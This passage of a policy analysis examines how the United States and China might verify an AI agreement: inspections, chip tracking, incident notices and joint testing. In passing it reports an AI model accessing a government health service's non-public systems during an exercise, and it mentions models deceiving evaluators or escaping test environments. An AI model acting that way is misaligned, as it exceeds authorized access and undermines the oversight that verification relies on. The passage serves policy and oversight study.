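At home, the Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach Vance praised in remarks covered in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light one-page pact. Trump called it "morally binding" and vowed the same day not to "stifle" AI.

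The accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behavior, such as hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

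None of this would tell another government whether a company had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The auditors will examine whether a company's safeguards work and report to its board. The accord could still help later, because a company that keeps records good enough for an outside auditor will have less to build if Congress ever requires it to report training runs. The accord allows for legislation, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

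In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An intelligence chief would presumably see any proposal for Chinese inspectors first as a counterintelligence problem.

### Evaluators inside laboratories

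Some American developers have offered more than the accord asks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI laboratories, and Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

Testing by an American evaluator has little in common with foreign inspection, except that both bring an outsider into the company. The evaluator can sign a confidentiality agreement that American courts will enforce, and a company that distrusts one evaluator can look for another. The evaluator is also there partly to help the developer, which benefits from learning that its model is dangerous before anyone else does.

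Chinese inspectors would answer to a rival government and could take home what they had learned, beyond the reach of American courts. Beijing would choose them, and Washington could at most object. The better evaluators do their job, the more they learn about how the laboratory trains its models, which is what the company would want to keep from a Chinese competitor.

The Soviet inspectors in Utah are a closer precedent, because they worked for the rival government and checked only long vehicles at the gate. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a Chinese inspector who reads a sealed meter at the edge of a data center and never meets the research staff.

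### Controls on chips abroad

The United States has been much more willing to monitor other countries' computing than to let others monitor its own. For several years it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released the new rule on November 16. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The unit measures a chip's peak speed, adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic. Linked data centers count as one, so a customer cannot avoid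 the rule by splitting its work among several sites.

This threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Commerce is therefore regulating clusters far smaller than the example rule would cover. Commerce measures how much computing a customer can access, which is easier to determine than what the customer did with it.

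The rule relies on companies to check one another. Suppliers must ask whether a data center's customers are Chinese-owned. If the data center won't say, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, although companies headquartered in the United States can report monthly instead.

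The rule may not last in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over that service. The bureau's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

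The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to carry or come with a mechanism for detecting diversion to countries such as China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and allowed periodic on-site audits as one option. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that an operator who can predict an audit can move the chips beforehand.

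Other options include reports from companies and signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

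Nvidia has since moved partway toward Foster's version. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia announced around the end of November that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. This shows that tracking is practical for customers who cooperate. It is much weaker evidence that tracking would work against smugglers, who would try to disable or deceive the software.

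In early December congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act for inclusion in the annual defense bill, but neither was law yet. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. Eastland notes that the Trump administration had been allowing sales of the older H200 case by case. If the ban passes, the president will have less to offer Beijing in return for inspections.

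These measures all give Washington information about American chips in other countries, but none gives a foreign government information about chips in the United States. They could also make a joint chip inventory harder to agree on, because China would be unlikely to declare smuggled chips if American prosecutors could use the declaration to trace the sellers. A senator's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

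The chemical weapons law suggests a partial solution. Congress kept environmental and workplace-safety officials off the inspection teams, presumably so that plant owners would not fear fines for unrelated offenses. An AI agreement could similarly bar export-control officials from using what inspectors learn, but Congress would probably resist because it is putting so much effort into catching smugglers.

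### Where Washington's limits probably lie

The table gives a best guess for each kind of measure. Every entry is an inference, since the United States has not negotiated an agreement of this kind before.

| Measure | Likely response | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese satellites watching American data centers | Accept | Conduct: the missile treaties protected satellite monitoring | Strong |
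| Advance declaration of large commercial training runs | Bargain | Conduct: missile data exchanges, but legal protection for research data | Moderate |
| Chinese inspectors at listed commercial data centers | Bargain | Conduct: Soviet inspectors in Utah, but the 2001 rejection | Weak, because the cases conflict |
| Relief from chip controls in return for inspections | Bargain over older chips, refuse for the newest | Conduct: H200 sales, the November rule and pending bills | Moderate |
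| Inspection of military or intelligence clusters | Refuse | Conduct: national-security exceptions in two laws | Strong |
| Logs or model data leaving the country | Refuse | Conduct: the ban on sending chemical samples abroad | Moderate, because it rests on an analogy |
| A cap on training or a halt | Refuse for now | Statements: Trump's vow not to "stifle" AI | Weak as a guide to later years |

The last entry is the most likely to change. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary government review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). A serious accident could lead him to support more oversight.

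The refusal to open military sites is much less likely to change. Congress wrote the two exceptions eight years apart, under presidents of different parties, and Mahley raised the same concern in between. A formal treaty would also need approval from two thirds of the Senate. A looser political agreement would avoid that vote, but the president could not use one to override the legal rights of the companies that own the data centers.

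## What China has accepted and refused

Chinese officials have said little in public about how to verify an AI agreement. The best guide to their position is how the government has responded when other countries asked to inspect sites in China. It has let foreign inspectors into chemical plants hundreds of times but has kept them away from its nuclear weapons.

### Chemical plants and missile launches

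By the end of 2024, China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other member, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). That is about 25 a year since the convention took effect in 1997. Of these inspections, 508 were at civilian industrial sites, so many Chinese chemical companies are used to foreign inspectors. The Chinese government reported this count itself, but the OPCW, which conducts the inspections, keeps its own records and could contradict it.

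The inspectors worked for an international body and made routine visits to declared sites. Nobody knows how China would respond to a challenge inspection. China also has a particular reason to like this convention, because Japan abandoned chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War, and the State Council Information Office wants the OPCW to strengthen its verification of their destruction.

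In 2002, China became the first recognized nuclear-weapon state to bring an Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency into force. The protocol mainly requires China to report nuclear dealings with countries without nuclear weapons, and it does not open China's weapons program to inspection.

China also supports two proposed treaties that would include verification. The United States rejected one of them, a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, in 2001. The other would ban the production of nuclear material for weapons. This support is weak evidence of what China would accept, because China gives up nothing by offering it while other countries block the negotiations.

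The closest Chinese precedent for declaring a training run in advance is notice of missile launches. China has an agreement with Russia to exchange such notices, and in September 2024 it warned several countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Other countries could see the launch, but the notice gave them no right to inspect the missile. The example rule would require more, because the other government would also monitor the training run.

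### The test-ban talks

China showed its views on inspection rules most clearly in the talks that produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, these were the first important multilateral disarmament treaty talks in which China took part from beginning to end, and the first in which it had great influence as a nuclear power.

In June 1996 the Chinese negotiator for the nuclear test ban treaty, Sha Zukang, told the other delegations that on-site inspections should be a last resort, used only in extreme circumstances. A United Nations press release, *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996), summarizes his speech. Sha wanted requests for inspections to rest mainly on data from the treaty's international monitoring stations, because the treaty's technical secretariat would calibrate and certify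 those stations. Evidence from a country's own satellites and sensors might supplement the data if it was technical, reliable, verifiable and lawfully obtained. He was "categorically against" inspections triggered by human intelligence, meaning spies and informants.

His reason was that countries' intelligence capabilities differ greatly, so a rich country with many satellites can gather much more evidence for accusing others than a poorer one can.

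Sha also had a recent grievance. In 1993 American officials had claimed that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually agreed to an inspection at a Saudi port, where Sha represented China and American advisers were present. The inspectors found none, and the United States refused to apologize.

China wanted each inspection to require approval from two thirds of the treaty's Executive Council, or 34 votes, but settled for 30 after bargaining with the United States. It also accepted a text that lets members cite evidence from their own lawful monitoring. When China signed, it added a declaration opposing the use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty in the name of verification.

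China has been slow to build even the stations it owns and runs. The CTBTO, the body preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban treaty, plans 12 facilities in China. The State Council Information Office lists six certifications, the earliest in December 2016, twenty years after China signed. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which may explain some of the delay.

If Beijing took the same position on AI, it would want any suspicion of a violation to start with data from shared instruments rather than an American intelligence report. It might accept an American satellite photograph of an unexplained data center as evidence, but it would reject a tip from a Chinese engineer, even though an insider may be the most likely source of evidence about a hidden training run.

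### Nuclear limits and the case against openness

China has never accepted limits on its nuclear forces in an agreement with the United States or Russia. When New START expired in February 2026, Beijing repeated that it would not join nuclear talks "at this stage" (AFP, 2026). China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said its forces were not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia, and accused Washington of trying to shift its own responsibility for disarmament (Fortune, 2026).

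China does have far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States or Russia, with about an eighth of the American total. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*.

Chinese policy on openness follows from this weakness. The State Council Information Office writes that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security. It considers openness about intentions and policies more useful at present than openness about capabilities. Its best example is China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which inspectors cannot verify.

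In 2013, the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang argued that China deters an attack by leaving the enemy uncertain whether a first strike would destroy all of China's missiles. On that view, publishing the number and location of those missiles would help a stronger enemy plan the strike, while China would gain little from learning the same facts about the enemy's much larger force.

The argument only partly applies to AI. China might lose from openness about chips, because it has fewer advanced ones than the United States, and a full inventory would show Washington the size of the gap and perhaps which chips were smuggled. But China might gain from openness about training runs, because Chinese developers follow American work closely and the side that is behind usually learns more from declarations.

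China has also halted arms-control talks over a separate dispute. American and Chinese officials met in November 2023, but in July 2024 Beijing suspended discussions on another round. The Foreign Ministry said that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024) and called on Washington to respect China's core interests (Wang, *Arms control consultations with US halted*, 2024). American inspectors could lose access to Chinese data centers for the same reason, whether or not either country had broken the AI agreement.

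On November 19, 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps toward limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it takes part. Trump said that morning that Chinese officials had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. If his account is accurate, China now has a condition for accepting limits, though the United States is unlikely to meet it.

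### American visits to Chinese buyers

The United States and China have also made two arrangements that let American officials carry out checks in China. The older one covers American exports with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools. Officials visit the buyer to confirm that it has the goods and is using them as promised. The two governments exchanged letters on these end-use visits in 1998 and agreed on more detailed procedures in 2004.

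American officials request a visit through China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges it with the company and accompanies them. This presumably lets Beijing treat the visit as cooperation between two governments rather than as American law enforcement in China. The American officials can look for the equipment and question the buyer, but they cannot arrive unannounced or choose to search another building.

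The visits stalled during the pandemic, and the United States responded with trade restrictions. In February 2022 the US Commerce Department placed 33 Chinese organizations on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for American suppliers to ship to them. In October the department added 31 more and announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, it would start adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days it would start moving the company to the Entity List, which brings much stricter controls. By December the Chinese ministry had cooperated in enough checks for the department to remove more than two dozen Chinese organizations from the Unverified List.

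This is good evidence that China will admit American officials when its companies would otherwise lose supplies. But the two deadlines add up to 120 days, and a cluster of about 29,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, before an inspection had to take place. The arrangement also covers only goods under American export controls, so inspectors could not use it to enter a data center full of Huawei chips.

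### Audit papers in Hong Kong

The other arrangement gave Americans access to documents. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American regulator, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors select some audits and read the working papers, which record what the auditors checked and found. For years China refused to let the board inspect papers held on the mainland, citing national sovereignty and state secrets.

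In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would bar a company's shares from trading in the United States after three years in which the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, could not inspect the company's auditor. The law put well over 100 Chinese companies at risk, including the internet company Alibaba. On August 26, 2022, the board signed an agreement on inspections with China's securities regulator and finance ministry.

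The board said it could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials, see the complete papers and interview the auditors. It said it could view certain information, such as personal data, without keeping copies. The Chinese regulator stressed in its announcement that the Americans would obtain the papers through Chinese authorities, who would also take part in the interviews. The two descriptions are compatible, and each government emphasized what it needed to defend at home.

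More than 30 of the board's staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. The board concluded in December that it had received complete access. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, which suggests that the firms had not prepared clean files for the inspectors.

Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading volume. The timing suggests that another motive was to keep sensitive companies' records out of future inspections.

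An AI agreement could copy much of this. American inspectors would choose a few declared training runs, and the Chinese developer would bring its records to a room in Hong Kong, where the inspectors could read the most sensitive ones without copying them. Beijing would probably first move sensitive projects out of the inspectors' reach, as it may have done with the state-owned companies. That did little harm in the audit case, because those companies also gave up their American listings. But an AI developer could move a training run to an excluded military site without giving up anything, and that would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

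### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for Chinese customers, to comply with American export controls. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden ways for an outsider to access or control the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for location tracking in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. The regulator published no technical evidence that any H20 contained such a function.

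Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that nobody should build kill switches into chips, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

Beijing had commercial reasons to complain, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and officials discouraged purchases of the H20 over the following weeks. But the complaint also fits the Global Initiative on Data Security of 2020, in which China called on technology suppliers not to install backdoors in their products.

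The suspicion looks better founded than it did in 2025, because the Chip Security Act has advanced and Nvidia has decided to require tracking software abroad. Chinese officials can reasonably ask what else an American monitoring feature might do.

Beijing would therefore probably refuse monitoring hardware that only Americans controlled, but it might accept other hardware, since it already accepts international certification of its test-ban stations. Equipment that both countries had designed and could examine would answer China's public complaint about the H20, but American officials could find the Chinese part of the design as hard to trust as Beijing finds American hardware.

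### Oversight of AI inside China

Chinese regulators already have some of the powers that a foreign inspector would want. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let them inspect training data and algorithms, and require the company being inspected to explain how it obtained and labeled the data. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a wider system of mandatory registration and testing, which Chinese regulators first built to control information online.

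These rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, the founder of Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that regulators can still examine how such a company trained its model, but that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service. A company that trained a very large model only for its own use might also fall outside the rules, so China would need new rules before it could promise to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP.

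China's guidance on dangerous models goes further than its binding rules. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national technical committee on cybersecurity, names the risks of AI systems improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators and breaking out of test environments. It asks developers to check safety during training. Zhao points out that the framework does not give independent evaluators a legal right to stay inside a laboratory while it trains a model. American developers have at least promised such access, though no federal law requires it.

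American leaders worry about the same risks, which should make it easier for the two governments to agree on what to report. Agreeing on access is harder. When Reuters asked in September 2026 about American calls to slow frontier development, China's Foreign Ministry answered that threat narratives and confrontation would disrupt AI governance, but took no position on any particular method of slowing down. Zhao notes that Dario Amodei's proposal combined a slower pace with blocking chip sales to China, so Beijing was likely to see it partly as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

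China also lacks an agency that could act as the inspectors' counterpart. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that several ministries and security services have a stake in frontier AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate its risks. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, add that many of the best technical experts work in private institutes that cannot make companies open their models or internal logs. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, which shows that the government can gain access, but it is less clear that officials would know what to measure there.

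For chemical weapons, China solved this problem by creating a national system in which several ministries coordinate declarations and inspections. It could do the same for AI, but officials who understand verification would have to be involved. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, rather than its arms-control department, led the Chinese delegation, according to the Asia Society.

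### Secrecy and data laws

Several Chinese laws would also constrain a foreign inspector. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. Exports of "important data" require a security review. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data that bear on national security and interests, even if they are not state secrets. Since May 2024, the state secrets law has required government bodies to protect "work secrets," unclassified information that could do harm if leaked.

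These categories are broad, so an inspector who copied a training log could not be sure that copying it was legal. An agreement could give official inspectors immunity, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but a private auditor might not have that protection. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five of its Chinese employees.

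The laws are less of an obstacle if the leadership wants a deal, because most of them allow disclosure with official approval. In April 2022, a few months before the audit agreement, China's securities regulator proposed dropping a rule that Chinese authorities had to lead on-site inspections of Chinese companies listed abroad. American negotiators would have to persuade Congress to change the equivalent US laws. But Chinese officials can withdraw approval as quickly as they grant it, and a foreign inspector could hardly expect a Chinese court to restore it.

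The State Council Information Office also makes the broader claim that China has a right to jurisdiction over information infrastructure, data and related activities on its territory. That claim covers data centers. Beijing could still consent to inspections, but it would probably insist that the Chinese government, not the company or the inspector, control what leaves the data center.

### Where Beijing's limits probably lie

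China has not negotiated an agreement of this kind either, so the judgments in this section are inferences. They distinguish what China has done from what its officials have only said.

| Measure | Likely response | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious AI incidents | Accept | Conduct: notices of missile launches | Moderate |
| American satellites watching Chinese data centers | Accept, perhaps without saying so | Conduct: signed a test-ban treaty that protects lawful satellite monitoring | Moderate, because China has not ratified it |
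| Advance declaration of large commercial training runs | Bargain | Conduct: declares chemical plants, but not nuclear forces | Moderate |
| International inspectors at listed commercial data centers | Bargain | Conduct: 508 chemical inspections of civilian industry | Moderate, because a data center holds different secrets |
| American inspectors reading training records | Bargain, with Chinese officials involved | Conduct: the audit agreement | Weak, because it is one case under heavy pressure |
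| American-designed monitoring hardware | Refuse | Conduct and statements: the H20 dispute | Moderate, because commercial motives also played a part |
| Inspections based on spies or informants | Refuse | Statements: the 1996 speech and declaration | Moderate, because they are old but explicit |
| Inspection of military clusters | Refuse | Conduct: no foreign inspection of its nuclear weapons | Strong |
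| An equal cap on training | Refuse while China is behind | Conduct: stays out of nuclear limits | Weak, because it rests on an analogy |

The entries marked "bargain" depend on what Washington offers. In both trade cases, China gave American officials access because its companies stood to lose supplies or investors. Washington already withholds its best chips, so it has less left to threaten China with. The obvious offer would be to relax those controls. Sheehan argues that the United States should refuse to trade chips for Chinese action on safety, because a government that acts only as a concession will do so half-heartedly. His argument is persuasive for safety research, which depends on effort and goodwill, but weaker for inspections. China opened its audit papers under the threat of delisting, and the inspectors were still able to find serious faults.

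## The case for starting with incident notices and joint tests

The United States and China have agreed in principle to tell each other about serious AI incidents. Some specialists think they should build on that and leave inspections for later. David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, argued against any deal to slow development in September 2026, saying of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Supporters of small steps agree with much of his assessment but think the two governments should begin with exchanges that need little trust. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told Broadband Breakfast that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, and that the presidents only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

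An incident notice can describe what a model did and which systems it reached without revealing how the developer trained it. Notices would also be useful even if the two countries never limited AI. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington would want Beijing to know that it was an accident, and Beijing would want to know whether it was. Both governments would gain from the notice, whereas each might gain by cheating on a training limit.

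The channel would also give both governments practice. Each would need officials to collect and assess companies' reports, and those officials could later handle declarations of training runs above 10^26 FLOP. If the governments cannot agree on what counts as an incident, they are unlikely to agree on what counts as a training run, especially when a developer has split one among several sites.

### The official talks so far

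The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Official engagement on AI safety then stopped for two years, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue on AI. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope, according to the newsletter aisafetychina, while Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The Straits Times reports in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments did not formalize the idea at the time.

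On September 20, after meeting Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the dialogue now existed. He added that the United States had proposed a system of notices for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks had taken place two years earlier, so Beijing was evidently counting from the start of a new series.

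An advantage of placing AI under trade talks is that Bessent and He already meet regularly and can reach their presidents quickly. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could now interrupt the AI talks, as arms sales to Taiwan interrupted the nuclear talks in 2024. The Korea Times article argues that the AI talks must stay separate from the economic contest because existential risks should not be used as leverage.

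The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had proposed a joint statement by the two presidents after the September dialogue. The governments published separate texts instead. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. It also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence." *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced the same dialogue and channel but called the subject artificial intelligence throughout.

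The difference is harmless if "super intelligence" is only Trump's preferred name for AI. It would matter if American officials later argued that the channel covered only the most capable models, because a fairly ordinary model can also break into a hospital network.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary did not list testing or human control as areas of work (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026), so Beijing had not publicly confirmed the exchange on testing that Bessent expected.

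Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that "no major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Under the narrower version, a drone could presumably choose its own target in a minor operation.

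No written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is hard to see how anyone could, since an outsider watching a missile launch cannot tell whether a person approved it.

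The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on November 27. It wrote that both sides had confirmed the date, but it did not name the officials who confirmed it. Public reports do not make clear whether the meeting took place or produced anything.

### What the channel lacks

The two governments have not said publicly which incidents require a notice, who will send and receive notices, or what the recipient should do next. The September texts also give neither side a way to check whether a notice is accurate or complete.

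The threshold for notices would make a large difference. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. It reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's suggested trigger, unauthorized access by an AI agent, would have required Washington to notify Beijing. But Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that standard, Washington would not have had to give notice.

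A low threshold for notices would produce so many that officials might stop reading them carefully, while a high one would exclude near misses that could help both governments anticipate a larger accident. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, suggested separating accidents and unexpected behavior during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She proposed notifying both leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

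Even with an agreed threshold, Washington might not learn of an incident. No federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The White House accord doesn't require its signatories to notify regulators either. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches and hacking, but it is not a regulator.

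The government also needs people who can judge whether a company's account is plausible. The main American agency for testing AI, a Commerce Department center called CAISI, has an annual budget of $15 million. Its British counterpart has almost $90 million, although Britain released only one notable model in 2025 and the United States released 59. China still has no single agency in charge of this work.

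The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a fuller structure in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups, each with a lead agency, technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. The two sides would also review incidents together afterward. These reviews would probably be the most useful part for verification, because officials would have to explain what evidence they had and could ask each other for more.

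The institute's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air. The two militaries met in Shanghai in November 2026 and reviewed how both had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. The agreement has lasted nearly three decades, but Beijing canceled meetings under it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. If either side could suspend an AI channel in the same way, the channel might be closed when an accident was most likely to look like an attack.

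### Joint tests and joint research

Joint tests would go a little further than notices because both sides would produce evidence and compare it. The simplest version uses an open model, whose weights anyone can download. American and Chinese evaluators would agree on a test, run it separately on the same model and compare scores. Neither side would see inside the other's laboratories. American, British and Singaporean government institutes tried something similar in November 2024 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. If the scores differed, the evaluators would have to find out why, which would be useful preparation for any rule that requires tests before release. Two countries cannot easily enforce a common standard if their evaluators get different results from the same model.

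The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers shared approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering novel pathogens and evading human control, among the most valuable possible results of US-China engagement. It would leave less sensitive exchanges to unofficial meetings of experts, known as Track II dialogues. China has plenty of room to improve, since only five of ten leading developers there reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in The Korea Times.

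Some tests are too dangerous to share in full. A good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen contains information about designing pathogens, and a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help anyone trying to defeat them. Evaluators could start with tests of whether a model deceives them or tries to escape a restricted environment, although developers would learn from even these how to pass.

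Chinese commentary offers some support for work on testing. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the US-China AI dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. In an essay, the Tsinghua scholar Dong favors rigorous pre-release tests that third parties can repeat, and records that show which model ran and what it did. But an opinion article and a scholar's essay are weak evidence of what Beijing would agree to.

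Scientists could also work together on verification itself. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares areas of research by how much cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. It concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

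Two of them, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, also contributed to the paper that the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, 2026. Its other ten authors are Sabrina Shih, Song Yuxin, Lu Chuanying, Zhang Xueyu, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, José Jaime Villalobos, Jeffrey Ding, Christoph Winter, Jona Glade and Wang Dong. Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation to discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, three approaches they call complementary.

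Under the example rule, oversight might mean that an evaluator reads a developer's training records, proof might mean showing cryptographically that those records are genuine, and infrastructure might mean taking readings from the data center's own equipment. An evaluator cannot easily tell whether someone has altered the records, so proof and infrastructure would make up for this weakness in oversight.

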